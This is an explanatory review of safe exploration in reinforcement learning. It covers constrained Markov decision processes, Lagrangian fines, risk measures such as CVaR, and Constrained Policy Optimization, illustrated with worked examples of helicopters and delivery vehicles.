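# Safe exploration as constrained reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2020

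## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous, and what researchers asked for in 2016

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Safe exploration is the problem of doing this without causing unacceptable harm along the way. The system has to try actions before it knows what they do, and outside a simulator some actions break things or hurt people in ways that later learning cannot repair. Between 2016 and 2020, machine learning researchers turned this concern into a problem they could measure. Some had the system maximise its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm under a set limit. Others blocked dangerous actions before they happened.

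### A helicopter that learns to hover

A small robot helicopter can learn to hover by trial and error. At each moment it is in some state, which includes its position, speed, tilt and rate of turn. The agent, which is the learning program at the controls, chooses an action, here a setting for the rotors. The helicopter then moves to its next state, partly by chance because the wind varies, and the agent receives a reward. The reward might be zero for holding position exactly, slightly negative for drifting, and a large negative number for a crash. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action in each state. An episode is one attempt, from take-off to landing or crash, after which somebody puts the helicopter back on its pad for the next one. This reset is trivial in a simulator, but a real crash may destroy the helicopter.

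RL researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards at successive steps, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

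Two features of this set-up matter for safety. First, the penalty for a crash is simply added to the other rewards and penalties, so a policy that risks crashing can still have a higher expected total than a safer one if it avoids enough penalties for drifting. Second, the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards, so in the basic version of the method it has to crash before it learns that crashing is bad.

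### Why the usual ways of exploring ignore danger

An agent that always repeated whatever had worked best so far would tend to settle on the first tolerable policy it found. So it has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best now in order to learn about the environment. The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy action selection, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the best-known action, and with probability ε it takes a random one. If ε is 0.1 and the helicopter's controller acts ten times a second, the agent makes about one random move every second. The rule ignores height, so these moves are as frequent at one metre, where one may well destroy the helicopter, as at thirty metres, where they hardly matter.

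Cliff walking, a standard textbook exercise, shows the danger of learning by trial and error. An agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along one edge. It loses one point for every step and a hundred for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. A common algorithm, Q-learning, learns the best route, which runs right along the edge. But one action in ten is still random during training, so the agent keeps falling off. Q-learning therefore scores worse during training than an algorithm that takes its own random moves into account and learns a longer route away from the edge.

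Optimism is the other common rule. In *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent keeps a model of its environment that initially assigns the maximum possible reward to every action in every state. The agent plans the best course through this model, follows it, and corrects the model as observations come in. Untried actions look at least as good as any it has tried, so the agent tries them. The method provably achieves near-optimal average reward in polynomial time. But it also gives the helicopter a reason to fly upside down near the ground if it has never done so before.

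Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimistic exploration can trap an agent in terrain with one-way drops. In small grid worlds, where the agent could descend any cliff but climb only one level at a time, an adapted R-MAX explorer went down a drop and got stuck before it had seen the whole map. They then simulated a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre patch of Mars, able to go down slopes of 45 degrees but up slopes of only 5. An explorer with a bonus for visiting poorly known ground promptly trapped itself in a crater. A planner that kept a 0.98 probability of being able to return to its starting point could continue exploring, and over 15,000 steps it learned more than twice as much about the terrain.

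### What the 2016 paper argued

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the problem of safe exploration to a much wider audience. Olah's announcement on Google's research site, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), called the existing debate about AI risk mostly hypothetical and speculative. In response, the group, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, looked for problems that people could run experiments on. They chose five, all concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. In two of the five, the designer has specified the wrong objective. In safe exploration, the objective can be right and the agent can still cause harm because it acts before it knows enough. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but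 should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

Amodei and colleagues named epsilon-greedy and R-MAX as exploration rules that make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Random moves are also an inefficient way to learn. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a test problem in which a naive agent can reach a treasure chest only through random deviations, and the expected learning time grows as 2 to the power N with the size N of the problem. The remedy is "deep" exploration, where the agent commits to a course over many steps because it leads somewhere worth learning about. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this could do more harm than random moves. An agent can correct one bad random movement of the rotors with its next action, but if it has committed to learning about long dives, it will not correct the dive.

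"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that an agent should be able to explore sensibly while still ignorant of most things, because predicting that an action is dangerous often requires far less information than knowing exactly what it would do. For example, somebody who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. The example is persuasive about people, but it is less clear what it implies for an agent that starts with no prior knowledge. The rules described above also have no way to use such knowledge, even if somebody supplies it.

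In 2016, engineers mostly hard-coded protections to keep agents safe while they explored. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of an RL helicopter. Whenever it gets too close to the ground, a fixed collision-avoidance sequence takes over from the policy and, for instance, spins the propellers to gain altitude. The paper accepts this approach where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. The helicopter fits quite well, since measuring height is enough to detect the main danger and one response deals with it. For an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, designers would have to anticipate each way of failing and build a separate detector and remedy for it. The paper argues that hard-coding against every possible failure is unlikely to be feasible in such domains, and that a general method would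 save engineering effort even for the helicopter.

The case for new research in the safe exploration section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" rests on the expectation that agents would become more autonomous and move into settings where nobody could list every possible failure in advance. The section does not describe any RL system that had done serious damage while exploring, and it acknowledges that existing projects often avoided the problem.

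### Six routes, most of them older than 2016

Research on safe exploration began before this paper. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their five problems and referred readers to existing reviews, including García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). That survey includes work on risk-averse objectives from 1972 and traces the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. It also contains the complaint that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". The 2016 paper added a short list of six routes to safe exploration and considered whether each could work for the deep neural networks that had recently transformed RL. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) still drew on this list, and on the survey, to sort the methods of its day.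 Most of the routes can be read as different answers to the question raised by the tiger, which is where the agent's advance knowledge of danger is supposed to come from.

Risk-sensitive performance criteria change what the agent maximises. García and Fernández reproduce an example from 1994 in which one policy earns 311 points on average and another earns 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. In the worst case, the first earns 44 and the second still earns 310. Ordinary RL picks the first policy because its average is one point higher, while a worst-case criterion picks the second. Milder criteria subtract a penalty for variance or limit the probability of a very bad result. A 2003 experiment in a cliff world with random disturbances found pure worst-case learning extremely pessimistic. Under any criterion, the agent can only weigh bad outcomes it has some way of estimating. As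 of 2016, these methods had not been tested with deep networks, though researchers thought some of them would carry over.

Demonstrations give the learner knowledge from someone who can already do the task. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the exploration algorithms of the time drove a system towards the states it understood least, which may well crash an autonomous helicopter. In their approach, a teacher flies first, and the learner fits a model of the dynamics to the recorded flight, computes a good policy in that model and tries it on the real helicopter. They proved that, given the initial demonstration, the learner can reach near-optimal performance without explicit exploration.

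That is a strong result, but it depends on the teacher. García and Fernández object that the quality of the demonstrations limits the learner, and that trying to improve on them again raises the question of what to do in a state the teacher never visited. The compromise suggested in 2016 was to build a baseline policy from demonstrations and limit how far later exploration may stray from it.

In simulation, an agent can crash without causing real damage. Since no simulator captures everything, Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. They proposed that an agent learn about danger in simulation and then behave more conservatively outside it. Training in simulation was already common, especially for robots, and it remains the obvious option. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents it as one solution for drones, which cannot crash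 thousands of times in the real world. Real-world use has been slower to follow. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that most RL applications were only simulations and did not take safety into account.

Bounded exploration needs a region where even the worst action does limited harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try nearly anything, because a person or another controller has time to rescue it. An agent with a model of its own motion can also check before acting whether an action would take it out of the safe region. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists several ways to define that region, such as staying where actions are reversible or keeping the probability of a huge negative reward small. Another way is to use separate functions for safety and performance, and try to satisfy constraints on the safety function with high probability.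 The paper gives one sentence to this last idea, which resembles the constrained Markov decision process, the model that Gu and colleagues later described as a common basis for safe RL.

Trusted policy oversight lets the agent take any action from which a policy that people already trust could recover, according to a model of the environment, instead of confining it to a fixed region. A helicopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could pull out in time. This permits much bolder flying than a minimum height would, but safety now depends on the model. If the model overestimates how quickly the helicopter climbs, the agent may be allowed to make dives that end in a crash.

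The remaining approach is for the agent to ask a human before doing anything risky. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expresses doubt about this, because an agent may take too many exploratory actions for anyone to check, or take them too fast for anyone to judge. The agent would also have to tell risky actions from harmless ones itself and find something safe to do while it waited for an answer, which is difficult for a helicopter in mid-air.

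Earlier attempts suggest how hard that first judgement is. García and Fernández describe a 1997 method in which the learner asks for help when its estimates for the best and worst available actions are close, on the theory that it must be unsure. This fails in a maze, where the true values of the actions are nearly equal. Their own method asked for help when the current state was too far from any state the learner already knew, but they conceded that by then it might be too late.

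### The test suite they called for

The paper proposed experiments for each of its five problems. For safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues proposed a suite of toy environments in which unwary agents would explore harmfully, but in which the possible catastrophes had enough pattern that a clever agent could predict and avoid them. The second condition is harder to meet, but if an agent can discover a pit only by falling into it, the environment measures little more than luck. Clues beforehand let researchers distinguish an agent that uses them from one that does not.

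Tests somewhat like this already existed in autonomous helicopter competitions and in Mars rover simulations such as Moldovan and Abbeel's. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned that the catastrophes in any one test might be peculiar to it, so an agent could learn to avoid them without learning anything about danger in general. The helicopter contests had another gap. García and Fernández note that the organisers of the 2009 RL competition scored performance after the learning phase, so a crash during learning did not count against an entrant.

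"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked for a broad set of environments with conceptually distinct pitfalls, where an unwary agent would receive an extremely negative reward. The catastrophes were to be both physical and abstract. The paper gave no example of an abstract catastrophe, but deleting a database would presumably qualify. The proposed suite was modeled on bAbI, a collection of simple question-answering tasks that researchers used as a common benchmark for reading comprehension. The eventual goal was a single architecture that could learn to avoid the catastrophes in every environment.

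## Constrained Markov decision processes: a reward to maximise and a cost to keep under budget

The test suite that Amodei and colleagues asked for in 2016 would still have measured harm and success on a single scale of reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) measures them separately. It is an MDP with one or more cost functions added. A cost function is a signal that records unsafe events, for instance 1 whenever a robot bumps into someone and 0 otherwise. For each cost function the designer sets a cost budget, written d, which is the highest expected total cost that a policy may run up. With one cost function, the task is to find the policy π that

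maximises J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, γ is the discount factor, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring.

The constrained Markov decision process is older than deep RL. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Altman proved that if there are finitely many states and actions and some policy can meet the budgets, then there is a best policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose between actions at random. If the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find this policy. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and total reward and total cost are both weighted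 sums of those frequencies. A robot with a camera and a neural network has far too many states for this method, and it does not know the transition probabilities.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained RL as the standard formalism for safe exploration, with CMDPs as the usual way to specify acceptable policies. Their experiments left out the discount factor. Discounting can distort a safety constraint. If γ is 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as a collision at the start.

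### Two routes and a budget of 0.1

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take either of two routes. The fast route has a reward of 10 per trip and an expected cost of 0.4. The slow route has a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 0.05. The cost budget is 0.1 per trip.

Always going fast has an expected cost of 0.4, four times the budget of 0.1, while always going slow uses only half the budget. If the vehicle goes fast with probability p, its expected cost is 0.4p + 0.05(1 − p), which reaches 0.1 when p is 1/7. The best policy therefore takes the fast route with probability 1/7 and earns an expected reward of 6 + 4/7, or about 6.57, per trip.

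An optimal policy for a constrained MDP (CMDP) may have to choose some actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, concedes that this is hard to get people to accept in applications such as autonomous driving, where they want to know why the system did what it did. But ruling out randomising would lower the vehicle's reward here from 6.57 to 6, and in other problems the loss can be as large as the gap between the best and worst policies. In a large CMDP, it can also be intractable even to check whether any non-random policy meets the constraints. An optimal policy for a problem with n constraints only needs to randomise in at most n states.

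Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the best policy also depends on where the agent starts. The budget applies to the average cost over starting points, so if half the agent's episodes begin in a safe place and stay under budget, the other half can go over it.

### The Lagrangian method as an adjustable fine

The most common way to train an agent under a budget is the Lagrangian method. It charges the agent a fine of λ for each unit of cost and changes the fine as training goes on. Formally, it looks for the solution of

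max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

If the policy is over budget, increasing λ lowers this expression without limit, so no over-budget policy can be a solution. If the policy is under budget, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward is left. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for a while on the reward minus the penalty and adding a multiple of J_c(π) − d to λ. This second update raises λ when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget, but never below zero.

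OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a benchmark for constrained RL, explains the method's appeal with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, the designer fixes the size of the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained RL, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

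Ray and colleagues make two arguments against a fixed penalty. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that produces a safe policy does not keep the agent safe while it learns.

The route example supports the argument about choosing a fine, because no fine makes the vehicle use exactly its budget of 0.1. The fast route nets 10 − 0.4λ and the slow route 6 − 0.05λ, which are equal at λ = 4/0.35, or about 11.4. With a fine of 5, 10 or 11, the vehicle always takes the fast route, at a cost of 0.4 each time. With a fine of 12, it always takes the slow route, at a cost of 0.05.

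The argument about learning is weaker than it looks, because an adjustable penalty has the same defect. The penalty often starts at zero and rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit.

The case against fixed penalties has since spread beyond RL. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learking*, describe a search for a penalty that would leave a neural network with half its connections. The search took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one. They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty during training, and 15 of the same 20 values worked as the speed of adjustment. It reached 84% accuracy,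 against 74% for the fixed penalty that came nearest the target. Ramirez and colleagues admit that a finer search might well have found a fixed penalty that worked, but they argue that a poorly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas a poorly chosen speed usually only delays the solution.

They add an argument about accountability that seems at least as important for safety. Anyone can check a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning.

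Fixed penalties still suit preferences that have no natural threshold, and they need no extra machinery. The Lagrangian method can oscillate or fail to converge, and the usual remedies add settings to tune. A policy also gains nothing under a budget by being safer than required. In the route example, policies with costs of 0.05 and 0.1 are equally acceptable, so the one with the higher reward is preferred. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost doesn't make the system usefully safer. That is plausible for a requirement that a robot arm stay a metre away from people, but less so for a limit on the rate of injuries.

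### Whether a reward can replace a constraint

The "reward hypothesis", which Szepesvári's essay attributes to the RL researcher Rich Sutton, is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that is right, a constraint should be unnecessary, because the reward could include it.

The obvious way to do so, finding the perfect fine and then fixing it, gives the right value for the problem but does not pick out the right policy. In the route example the perfect fine is 4/0.35, or about 11.43. At that level both routes net about 5.43, so any mix of them is optimal for the fined reward. The right policy goes fast exactly one time in seven, but always going fast scores just as well and incurs four times the permitted cost. Szepesvári calls the mistake of relying on a fixed fine the scalarization fallacy. The value is still correct, since 5.43 plus a refund of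 11.43 × 0.1 for the permitted cost comes to 6.57.

The essay compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, even always playing rock. But a player who always plays rock will lose once the opponent adjusts. Playing all three equally at random is the only strategy an opponent can't exploit. In a CMDP, the fine plays the role of the opponent, and the right policy is the one that no change in the fine could exploit.

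Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove more generally that no fixed reward attached to states and actions can express a broad class of problems that includes CMDPs. Their solution is also a game, in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

A constraint does not in general reduce to a fixed reward over the same states and actions, but it can reduce to a reward that keeps changing in response to the agent. This is why Lagrangian methods can still rely mostly on ordinary RL algorithms. Ray and colleagues cite the reward hypothesis to argue that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. Their argument is compatible with Szepesvári's result because they apply the hypothesis to the cost signal, which they keep separate from the reward.

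A fixed penalty coefficient works even less well with neural networks. In the route example, the right mixture is at least among the optimal policies when the coefficient is exactly right. Ramirez and colleagues give a small problem where even that fails. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit. A coefficient below 1 gives the solution that ignores the limit, and a coefficient above 1 pushes sin x to zero. At exactly 1 these two extremes tie, and the correct answer between them is never optimal. The Lagrangian method found the correct answer at every limit they tested, but only after they damped the changes in the coefficient.

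### What an average cannot tell apart

An expected cost is an average, and very different patterns of harm can have the same average. Suppose one car scrapes a bollard once every ten trips, at a cost of 1, and another kills somebody once every 10,000 trips, at a cost of 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per trip, so both meet a budget of 0.1.

A designer could respond by setting the cost of a death at a million, which would raise the second car's average to 100 and rule it out. The CMDP also allows deaths to have their own cost function and budget. Either way, somebody has to specify an acceptable rate of deaths. Gu and colleagues warn that a budget of zero, the natural choice, may lead to very poor reward.

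Rare harms are also hard to learn from. A Lagrangian method has to estimate the expected cost from recent experience. If it uses batches of 100 trips, the lethal car will incur no cost in about 99 batches out of 100, and the fine will keep falling. In the remaining batch, somebody dies and the average cost jumps to 10, a hundred times the budget.

### Stricter limits and what they require

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens by requiring the probability that total cost reaches some level C to stay below a small number δ. The choice of C matters a great deal. If C is so low that any cost counts, and δ is 1%, the constraint rejects a car that scrapes bollards on more than 1% of trips but accepts one that kills people on fewer than 1%. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends chance constraints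 where failure is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. It points out that where losses vary in size, a chance constraint doesn't account for how far they exceed the threshold.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of it. CVaR is the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of trips. It is 1 for the car that scrapes bollards, because every trip in that car's worst 1% has a scrape. It is 10 for the lethal car, because one in a hundred of the trips in its worst 1% has a death.

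| Quantity to limit | Car that scrapes | Car that kills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any cost on a trip | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a cost of 1,000 or more | 0 | 0.01% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of trips | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 10 |
| Average cost of the worst 0.01% of trips | 1 | 1,000 |
| Highest cost at any single step | 1 | 1,000 |

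CVaR separates the two cars only if the designer looks far enough into the tail. At the worst 10% they still tie.

Both measures ask more of the agent than an expected cost does. Whether another risk is acceptable now depends on how much cost the agent has already run up, so Chow and colleagues add a running total to the state. For CVaR their algorithm also has to learn the threshold where the tail begins, alongside the policy and the fine. They use the formula

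CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) },

where Z is the total cost, 1 − α is the share of outcomes in the tail, and the best ν turns out to be the threshold itself. They proved that their algorithms converge, though only to policies that are locally optimal. And no formula removes the need for data. An agent that has to estimate its worst 0.01% of trips will see one such trip in every 10,000.

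An ordinary cost budget can sometimes replace a chance constraint, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, without discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than this number, so a budget of 0.001 keeps that probability at or below one in a thousand. The guarantee is conservative because an episode with 50 unsafe steps counts 50 times towards the expected cost.

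The strictest option is a limit on cost at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's motors, where exceeding the torque limit even once can cause permanent damage. A limit on average cost would not prevent this. The agent has to know roughly the cost of an action before taking it, and every state it can reach must have an acceptable action. Most methods rely on an external mechanism to check or correct the policy's choices. Wachi and colleagues note that such strictness usually lowers the reward.

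They also show that a total budget can become a limit on every step if it must hold in every episode, not just on average. The agent tracks its remaining budget, and no single step may cost more than that. The route example shows how much stricter a per-episode budget is. If the cost of 0.4 were the wear from each fast trip, and every trip had to stay within 0.1, the vehicle could never go fast.

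Some rules, such as "always avoid this area unless the alarm is on", fit none of these forms. Researchers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events, and extend the state with a record of which conditions the agent has met so far.

Despite these alternatives, the expected total is still the standard choice. Kushwaha and colleagues, in a survey revised in April 2026, call it the most common kind of constraint and assume it in most of the text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, lists expected, probabilistic and state-by-state limits as those safe RL has to enforce, and its chapter on safe RL begins with CMDPs and Lagrangian methods. The expected total is popular largely because it is convenient. An expected cost has the same mathematical form as an expected reward, so every algorithm that estimates one can estimate the other.

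### A budget met at the end and a budget met throughout

The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, not how to find one without using unacceptable policies along the way. This is a serious gap for safe exploration, because the harm that worried Amodei and colleagues happens during learning.

The route example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose the fine starts at zero and moves by ten times the overspend or underspend after each round, and the vehicle switches to whichever route is better after each change. The vehicle goes fast for the first four rounds, each at four times the budget, while the fine climbs from 0 to 12. Then it goes slow, the fine drifts down, and the process soon settles into a cycle. One fast round pushes the fine from 11 to 14, and six slow rounds bring it back to 11. Over each cycle the vehicle goes fast one time in seven,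 and its average cost is exactly 0.1. But it never holds the policy that solves the problem. For as long as training lasts, it alternates between a policy that is too cautious and one that exceeds the budget.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation. The usual guarantees for such algorithms bound the sum of violations over all of training, counting an episode under budget as a negative violation. In the cycle above, one episode over budget by 0.3 and six under by 0.05 give a total violation of zero. They point out that driving too cautiously in the next episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in this one. The guarantees therefore apply only to a policy drawn at random from all those the agent has held, and give little assurance of safety during learning.

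They count only the overspends instead, and give an algorithm whose total overspend grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. The algorithm damps the cycle by rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random and by pulling the fine towards zero. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state, and it still allows violations early on.

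Szepesvári attributes the oscillation partly to the relative speeds at which the fine and the policy change. In nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that used two speeds, the fine changed slowly and the policy quickly, as in the cycle above. In a simulation with one state and two actions, these speeds kept the policy swinging between extremes, while reversing them made the fine and the policy converge. Szepesvári knew of no complete proof that reversing the speeds works in general.

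For practical comparisons, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It counts every accident, including the earliest ones, which a score for the final policy would leave out. If the cost rate times the average episode length is at most d, the average episode during training kept to the budget. But because this is also an average, the cycle above would eventually come arbitrarily close to meeting the budget. Ray and colleagues concede that a run with wild swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

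Wachi and colleagues sorted the main algorithms by when they guarantee safety. Most of those that enforce a limit at every step guarantee safety both during and after training. Of those that learn by acting under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE (2022) has a guarantee during training in their table. The standard Lagrangian methods have no proven guarantee at either stage.

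## Constrained Policy Optimization: keeping each training step within the budget

A Lagrangian method corrects the policy only after the agent has exceeded the budget. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proposed checking the budget before each policy update instead. They presented Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) as the first general-purpose algorithm for constrained RL that guarantees the constraints are nearly met at every training iteration. Their motivating example was an industrial robot arm that could damage the factory or injure people working nearby while learning to assemble a new product.

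CPO has to predict a new policy's cost from data gathered under the current policy, because running the new policy to measure its cost may cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent.

### Predicting the effect of a small change

The prediction uses advantages. The reward advantage of an action, in a given state, is how much the expected total reward changes if the agent takes that action once and then goes back to its current policy. The cost advantage is the same quantity for cost. An exact formula connects these one-off changes to a lasting change from policy π to policy π′:

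J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where A_c is the cost advantage under the old policy, and the average runs over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there, with later steps counting for less.

Nobody knows in advance which states the new policy will visit, so CPO uses the states that the current policy visited, which is accurate only for small changes to the policy. Suppose a robot walks down the middle of a corridor, and a new policy would have it lean slightly to the left. A single lean looks harmless, because the old policy would steer the robot back to the middle. But the new policy leans at every step, so it may take the robot to a wall that the old policy never came near.

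CPO considers only policies close to the current one, to keep the prediction reasonable. These policies form the trust region, an idea from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the TRPO algorithm for RL without a budget. CPO measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average divergence over the states visited may not exceed a step size δ. With δ = 0.01, the value used in the 2017 experiments, the probability of any given set of actions can change by at most about 7 percentage points, on average across states.

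### One update, step by step

CPO first runs the current policy π_k and records a batch of experience, from which it estimates the policy's expected cost and the advantages. It then looks for the new policy that

maximises E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ,

where A_r is the reward advantage and d the cost budget. If the current policy is so far over budget that nothing in the trust region would meet it, CPO takes a recovery step. It ignores the reward and moves in the direction that reduces cost fastest, as far as the trust region allows.

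The delivery vehicle from the route example shows both cases. Its fast route costs 0.4 per trip and its slow route 0.05, against a budget of 0.1. Suppose it starts by taking the fast route on 5% of trips. With δ = 0.01, the first update can raise this to about 8% and the second to about 12.5%. The trust region would let the third update go to about 17%, but the budget stops it at one trip in seven (about 14%), which is the best policy within the budget. The vehicle stays there and never exceeds the budget, whereas the Lagrangian method cycled. If the vehicle starts at 50%, five recovery steps bring it down to about 17%, and it stays over budget until the sixth update brings it to one in seven.

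The example makes CPO look better than it is, because the vehicle makes only one decision per trip. Its policy cannot change which states it visits, so the predictions are exact.

A neural network has too many parameters for CPO to solve the full problem directly. The working version treats reward and cost as straight-line functions of the parameters, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one:

maximise g·x

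subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here x is the change in the parameters, g and b are the slopes of reward and cost, c is the amount by which the policy currently exceeds its budget (negative if it is under budget), and H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. With a single budget, the best step is proportional to H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν acts as the fine does in the Lagrangian method. CPO calculates ν from scratch at each update, choosing a value that makes the predicted cost fit the budget, rather than adjusting it gradually. It then shortens the step, if necessary, until the estimates from the batch satisfy the original constraints.

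*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Constrained Policy Optimization as more mathematically structured than a common Lagrangian alternative but more complex to implement. *CAPSULE* (2026), a paper on a rival approach, lists the method's drawbacks as substantial computation, bias from its approximations and noise from sampling.

### How far one update can exceed the budget

The theory begins with a stricter update than the one CPO uses. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost, and the margin grows with the distance between the old policy and the new one. Achiam and colleagues proved that, with a large enough margin, every policy in training stays within the budget and the expected reward never falls, provided the first policy meets the budget. But the margin is so steep when γ is close to 1 that the agent would hardly learn. CPO replaces it with the trust region in order to take larger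 steps, and this weakens the guarantee to

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in a state. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a change in behaviour has effects at every step, and the other because the changes gradually carry the agent into states for which the prediction had no data.

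With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is about 1,400. If no step can cost more than 1, any policy's expected discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100. The permitted excess is therefore 14 times the highest cost any policy could incur, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any policy. The 2017 experiments used γ = 0.995, which gives an excess of about 5,600 for the same ε, and their budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10.

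A smaller ε would help, and small policy changes tend to make it smaller. But reducing the excess to 1 in the first example would require an ε of about 0.0007, or a δ about two million times smaller. It is also impossible to measure ε reliably from a batch of experience, because ε is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has not visited, while the trust region limits only the average change.

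Under the bound, the possible excess shrinks with the square root of the step size. The excess is always measured from d, so one bad update does not add to the excess permitted in the next. The bound applies only when some policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the budget, so it does not cover recovery steps. A companion result of the same form limits how much expected reward an update can lose.

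The weakness at high discount factors affects the whole family of methods. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that TRPO and its variants perform best when γ is close to 1, where the existing bounds become useless. *ACPO* (2023) derives a separate bound for tasks that measure average reward and cost per step without discounting, because the 2017 bound does not apply to them.

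Even this loose guarantee applies only to the exact update, which nobody runs on a neural network. The practical version relies on linear approximations and on estimates from a limited batch of episodes, 50 in the largest experiment. The final check before each step uses the same estimates, so if they are wrong, it can accept a policy that is over budget.

Achiam and colleagues recognised this and added their own margin. They trained a small network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the task), and added that probability to the cost. This penalises the agent for approaching an unsafe state as well as for entering one. The approach is sensible, but it is a heuristic, and the network can learn what precedes unsafe states only from experience that includes them.

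### The Circle and Gather experiments

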